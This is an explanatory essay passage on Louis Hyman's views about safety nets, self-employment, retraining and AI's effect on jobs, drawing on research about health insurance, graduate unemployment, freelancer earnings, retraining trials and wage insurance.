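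The Affordable Care Act should have had a similar effect among younger people. From 2014 insurers had to accept customers with existing illnesses, and many people who bought their own policies got subsidies. Before the change, researchers at the Urban Institute and Georgetown University predicted that 1.5 million more Americans would become self-employed. In 2017 Bradley Heim and Lang Kate Yang compared states where the law changed the rules a great deal with states that already had similar rules, and found no overall rise in self-employment. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures don't show a surge either, since independent contractors made up the same share of workers in 2023 as in 2005.

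The quality of the cover may explain why Medicare had an effect and the Affordable Care Act had little. At 65, a worker can leave a company plan for public insurance that nearly all doctors accept, at a modest premium. A younger worker who leaves loses the employer's contribution and may have to buy a policy with a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying. Being able to buy insurance provides much less security than already having it. If Hyman is right about risk, universal cover should encourage more risk-taking than a market in which independent workers can shop for a plan, and either should encourage more than a basic income that people would have to spend on premiums.

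A French reform comes even closer to a minimum safety net. Before 2002, unemployed people who started a business risked losing their benefits. The reform let them keep part of their benefits while the business earned little, and return to full benefits if it failed. Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar and colleagues found that the number of new firms rose by about a quarter and the new firms survived about as well as earlier ones.

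The French scheme was much cheaper than a basic income because it supported people only while they were earning little. Its success strongly supports Hyman's claim that a safety net can encourage risk-taking, although the people it helped had already lost their jobs and so had less to lose than an employee with a salary. Ordinary American unemployment insurance generally excludes the self-employed, but Congress covered them during the pandemic until September 2021.

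## Retraining, schooling and what Hyman expects AI to do to jobs

Someone who loses a job can try working independently, as the French reform encouraged, or learn a new occupation through a *retraining* programme. Hyman doubted such programmes years before ChatGPT. In *The Myth Of Main Street*, a 2017 New York Times essay, he complained that Americans were "too fixated on 'upskilling' coal miners into data miners." He wanted programmes that would show people how to find online work with the skills they already had. This approach only works if machines leave enough of that work for people to do, and Hyman's expectations about this have shifted over the years.

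### From folding towels to writing code

At a congressional briefing in November 2017, Hyman compared the digital revolution to the shift from farming to industry (American Historical Association, 2017). He argued that factories and mines had made people work like robots, so robots should take over that work. He also called for a 21st-century New Deal to protect freelancers. The three historians on the panel jointly recommended job training, portable pensions and access to medical insurance.

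In August 2018, Hyman told WhoWhatWhy that no human should do the work of a machine. He expected "narrow AI," which recognises patterns and acts on them, to take over tasks such as driving and folding towels, leaving "less work to do." He said that what happened to the people it displaced would be "a political and business choice," and that historically there had always been something else for them to do.

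ChatGPT led Hyman to consider office work. In *It's Not the End of Work. It's the End of Boring Work* (2023), he argued that AI would remove the tedious parts of white-collar jobs but leave most of the jobs in place. For example, a clerk at a medical supply company could stop updating a spreadsheet of deliveries and spend the time finding out why a batch of medicine had gone missing. Hyman conceded that some shortsighted companies would cut staff, but suspected that most successful ones would give their workers harder problems.

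By 2026 Hyman sounded less settled. In an interview that year with the historian Angus Burgin, who was also a guest, he said that AI threatens college graduates and that new jobs may or may not appear. Such transitions are chaotic, he said, "especially when social legislation is lacking." Yet in *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, an essay he published on April 29, 2026, he wrote that new industries will create new tasks and that AI will make most people more productive and prosperous. He expects coders to lose their jobs but thinks demand for people who can design whole software systems will probably grow. The essay grew out of a public debate in autumn 2025 with Rama Chellappa, a Johns Hopkins AI researcher who was far more pessimistic.

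Hyman gives historical examples of machines both reducing and increasing employment in an industry. Mechanical threshers and other machines helped to reduce the share of Americans who farm from a majority to less than 2 percent. Ford's assembly line, by his account, cut the time needed to assemble a car from twelve and a half hours to about 30 minutes, but the company needed more workers because cheaper cars sold so well. When each car takes a twenty-fifth of the time, sales have to rise 25-fold to keep the total hours of work the same. Demand for cars had much more room to grow than demand for food, because people can eat only so much. Whether AI reduces employment in an office occupation therefore depends partly on how much more of that occupation's output customers want once it gets cheap, and Hyman doesn't estimate this for any occupation.

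Hyman is most hopeful about people who make and sell their own products. Producing for a world market used to require a factory. He calls AI a "great equalizer" because it lets someone with a laptop make digital products for a small niche. He doesn't expect a monopoly to take that advantage away. He argues that free models are only months behind the best paid ones, and that a chip that costs $10,000 today should cost about $300 in ten years even if progress is no faster than it has been for ordinary computer chips. But the tools will be cheap for everyone, so a person who can build an app in a weekend will compete with thousands of others who can do the same, and will still have to find customers.

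None of Hyman's known comments from 2025 or 2026 discusses portable benefits, a basic income or retraining. His 2025 posts on the social network Bluesky deal mostly with debt and the history of capitalism. His four April 2026 essays in the newsletter Computational History are about using AI, what it costs and who will control it. His remark about social legislation comes closest, but he didn't say which laws he meant.

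One can still infer a connection. If AI lets more people earn a living from a laptop, more of them will have no employer to insure them. Suppose a woman sells a scheduling app to 400 subscribers at $10 a month. She takes in $48,000 a year before costs, and the average annual premium for single coverage, $9,325, would take about a fifth of it. Hourly contributions from employers wouldn't cover her, because she has customers rather than an employer. She would need tax-funded cover, or a surcharge on each sale like the one that pays for New York's Black Car Fund. This inference assumes that people will leave their employers, but they might use the same tools in their existing jobs, as Hyman expected in 2023.

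### Does AI need a person to imagine the work?

Hyman is optimistic partly because he thinks a tool is useless without a person. He writes that AI "can only code what I imagine it to code." In *On having faith in your students* (2026), he reproduces an email warning his class that AIs "are not capable of sustained concentration," and that a chatbot's essay would therefore stay terrible however often they asked it to try again.

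METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and how often models complete them. In March 2025 the best models could complete tasks of about an hour half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put that length at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the pace held for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks.

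Hyman's claim about concentration is therefore out of date for software, although he was writing about ten-page essays on social theory, which can't be checked automatically. His claim about imagination holds up better. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these weaknesses may not protect people for long.

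Even if people must always decide what AI should make, that work might not require many of them. A manager who used to explain five projects to five programmers can now explain them to five AI agents. The programmers lose their jobs, even though the manager's imagination is still essential. Hyman accepts this for coders, but the same reasoning applies to any job in which one person carries out another person's ideas.

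### The warning about graduates

On the first day of class, Hyman tells his students that they will be worth nothing to the economy unless they can read, write and think better than machines. He also tells them that people have heard for centuries that they were replaceable, and that it wasn't true.

The job market has become harder for recent college graduates. PBS's *College graduates begin their job search* put unemployment among those aged 22 to 27 at over 5.5 percent in spring 2026, above the national rate. Recent graduates used to do better than workers as a whole. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened*, which follows unemployment by age and education to January 2026, also finds that job security changed most for the youngest and most educated workers. It warns that the samples are small and that causes other than AI, such as overhiring during the pandemic,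 may have contributed.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, examines whether AI played a part in this, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations that AI can largely do, such as software development and customer service, with other workers at the same firms. In the first version of the study, employment of the young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to the others since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Employment of older workers in those jobs held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

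This fits Hyman's description of a job as a bundle of tasks, but makes it less reassuring. Senior programmers also talk to clients and decide how a system should work, while beginners mostly do the routine coding that AI does well, so less of a beginner's job is left when a company automates that coding. Beginners also lose the practice that used to prepare them for senior jobs.

Researchers still disagree about why hiring of beginners is weak. *The Broken Ladder* (2026), by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, compared AI and remote work as explanations and found that remote work mattered more, according to the notes of the podcast The Context Window. That is plausible, since new employees are harder to teach from a distance. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports job growth in the occupations that young graduates usually enter, though some graduates may still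 be taking jobs that don't need a degree. Strohl, who directs Georgetown University's centre on education and the workforce, accepts that entry-level employment in AI-exposed occupations has fallen steeply but sees no unique "jobs apocalypse."

Hyman's warning is well founded for beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI. The evidence is weaker for graduates in general, and nobody has yet separated the harm caused by AI from the harm caused by remote work and a slowing economy.

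### Schools, and work with existing skills

Hyman told WhoWhatWhy in 2018 that people would need creativity, curiosity and care in the new economy, but that schools taught them to sit quietly and obey. He thought changing this culture would be harder than passing policies, and called it the great challenge of the century.

Hyman thinks historians can learn to read computer code by starting from a question they care about and letting AI write the code. In *Python for Reading* (2026), he compares this to how he learned to read French. He had failed a German exam after years of lessons about things like shopping for trousers, but he learned to read French in about six weeks from a book that began with philosophy and history. He requires students in his data class to use AI for coding. In his course on economic thought, students write their own essays and take oral exams, so he knows they have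 done the reading.

These ideas cover educating people before they start work and helping employees learn a new tool. They offer little to a 50-year-old whose employer has just closed and who needs an income within months. Better schools might make the next generation easier to retrain, but Hyman doesn't propose them as a response to layoffs.

His 2017 essay is more relevant to that 50-year-old. He thought a receptionist in New York's Finger Lakes could welcome visitors to a San Francisco office over the internet, and an Appalachian woodworker could sell custom pieces on Etsy. According to the podcast notes for *#100 The Myth of Main Street, Louis Hyman*, local governments could expand libraries' work introducing people to online marketplaces, and his institute at Cornell was working with companies and labour groups to connect rural New Yorkers to them.

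Alive Tampa Bay's *The Gig Economy Won't Help Dying Main Street* called Hyman's advice to take up independent work worse than telling miners to code. It argued that a worker who had lost a $30-an-hour factory job would be chasing gigs with no health insurance or pension. It cited average gig earnings of $647 a month in Atlanta and $960 in Los Angeles, and treated the higher figure as roughly what a full-time worker could expect. That is a mistake, because many people do gig work for a few hours a week on top of another job. But the objection about benefits is sound, because Hyman's essay didn't mention health insurance or retirement, which became central to his argument a year later.

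AI has since weakened the advice in another way. Hyman said that Americans could sell their English and their sense of how to communicate with other Americans, but chatbots now offer both very cheaply, which probably leaves the woodworker safer than the receptionist. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, one of the platforms he recommended, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Those in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less than freelancers in other fields. These early losses were small, but models have become much better since then.

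### What retraining achieves

The research firm Mathematica ran a trial of the general retraining system in the United States. Between 2011 and 2013, it randomly assigned about 35,000 people who came to public job centres in 28 areas to three groups. The first could get every service, including money for a course. The second could get one-to-one help from staff but no money for training, and the third could get only basic services, such as job listings. One-to-one help raised earnings, but Mathematica found little sign that the offer of training money raised them further over the next 30 months. Many people without that money found courses elsewhere, so the trial measured the value of the funding more than the value of the training. Thirty months may also be too short to show any gains from training, since trainees spend part of that time in class.

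Programmes that train people for a particular industry have done much better. They teach skills that local employers in fields such as health care or information technology are hiring for, and help people find jobs afterwards. Lawrence Katz, one of the two economists behind the 94 percent figure, reviewed four sets of randomised trials with Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg in 2022. Earnings rose 12 to 34 percent after training, mostly because participants got better-paid jobs rather than because more of them found work. For someone who would otherwise earn $30,000, that is $3,600 to $10,200 more a year. But programme staff chose applicants they thought would finish the course and succeed, and most participants had low wages to begin with. A laid-off programmer who used to earn $120,000 might gain much less.

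*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Benjamin Hyman, Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph, examined more than 1.6 million spells in federally funded job programmes from 2012 to 2023. Benjamin Hyman, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is a different person from Louis Hyman. The paper compared people who trained with similar people who only got help looking for work. Training raised earnings for people from AI-exposed occupations, but the gain was about 25 percent smaller than for people from less exposed ones. Those who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training.

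The second result supports Louis Hyman's doubts about turning miners into data miners, since the supposedly modern choice paid less. The first suggests that he was too quick to dismiss retraining. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, so the people who signed up for a course may have been more determined than those who didn't. The gains also came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. Retraining could help less if AI caused layoffs in many occupations at once, because there would be fewer openings to train for.

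### Living through the course

Even a good course costs people money while they take it. In an earlier study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, Benjamin Hyman found that people gave up about $10,000 in income while they retrained. After ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without the programme's help, but by then they no longer earned more each year. A family without savings may not be able to wait for the extra income.

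Unemployment insurance lasts up to 26 weeks in most states (Casselman, 2026, *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*), so it can run out halfway through a year-long course. Many of the workers most at risk from AI are unlikely to qualify for it. Laid-off employees can usually keep their company health plan for 18 months, but they have to pay the whole premium plus a small fee, which comes to nearly $800 a month for an average single policy. In *Employment and training for mature adults*, Osterman (2019) calls training "only one leg of a policy stool" and says people also need transport and childcare before they can use a course.

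Trade Adjustment Assistance came closer to covering these costs. It could provide people in training with income support for up to about two and a half years, and a related tax credit paid 72.5 percent of their health premiums. Congress let the credit expire at the end of 2021 and closed the programme to new groups of workers in July 2022. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon is drafting a bill to give extra income support to people who lose jobs to AI and retrain. In the same article, the economist Liya Palagashvili recommends portable benefits, which would help displaced workers freelance or start businesses. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions idle.

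*Wage insurance* partly answers that objection because it pays people only once they are working again. If a new job pays less than the old one, the government makes up part of the difference for a limited time. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered this to workers aged 50 and over, paying half the loss for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 a year to $36,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself.

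In 2016, President Obama proposed extending wage insurance to far more displaced workers, but Congress didn't act on it. Wage insurance would suit an office worker who has to accept a lower salary after losing her job to AI. It would be much harder to run for someone who becomes a freelancer, since there is no new wage to compare with the old one and income can change every month. A graduate who never gets a first job has no old wage to insure and usually can't claim unemployment benefits either.
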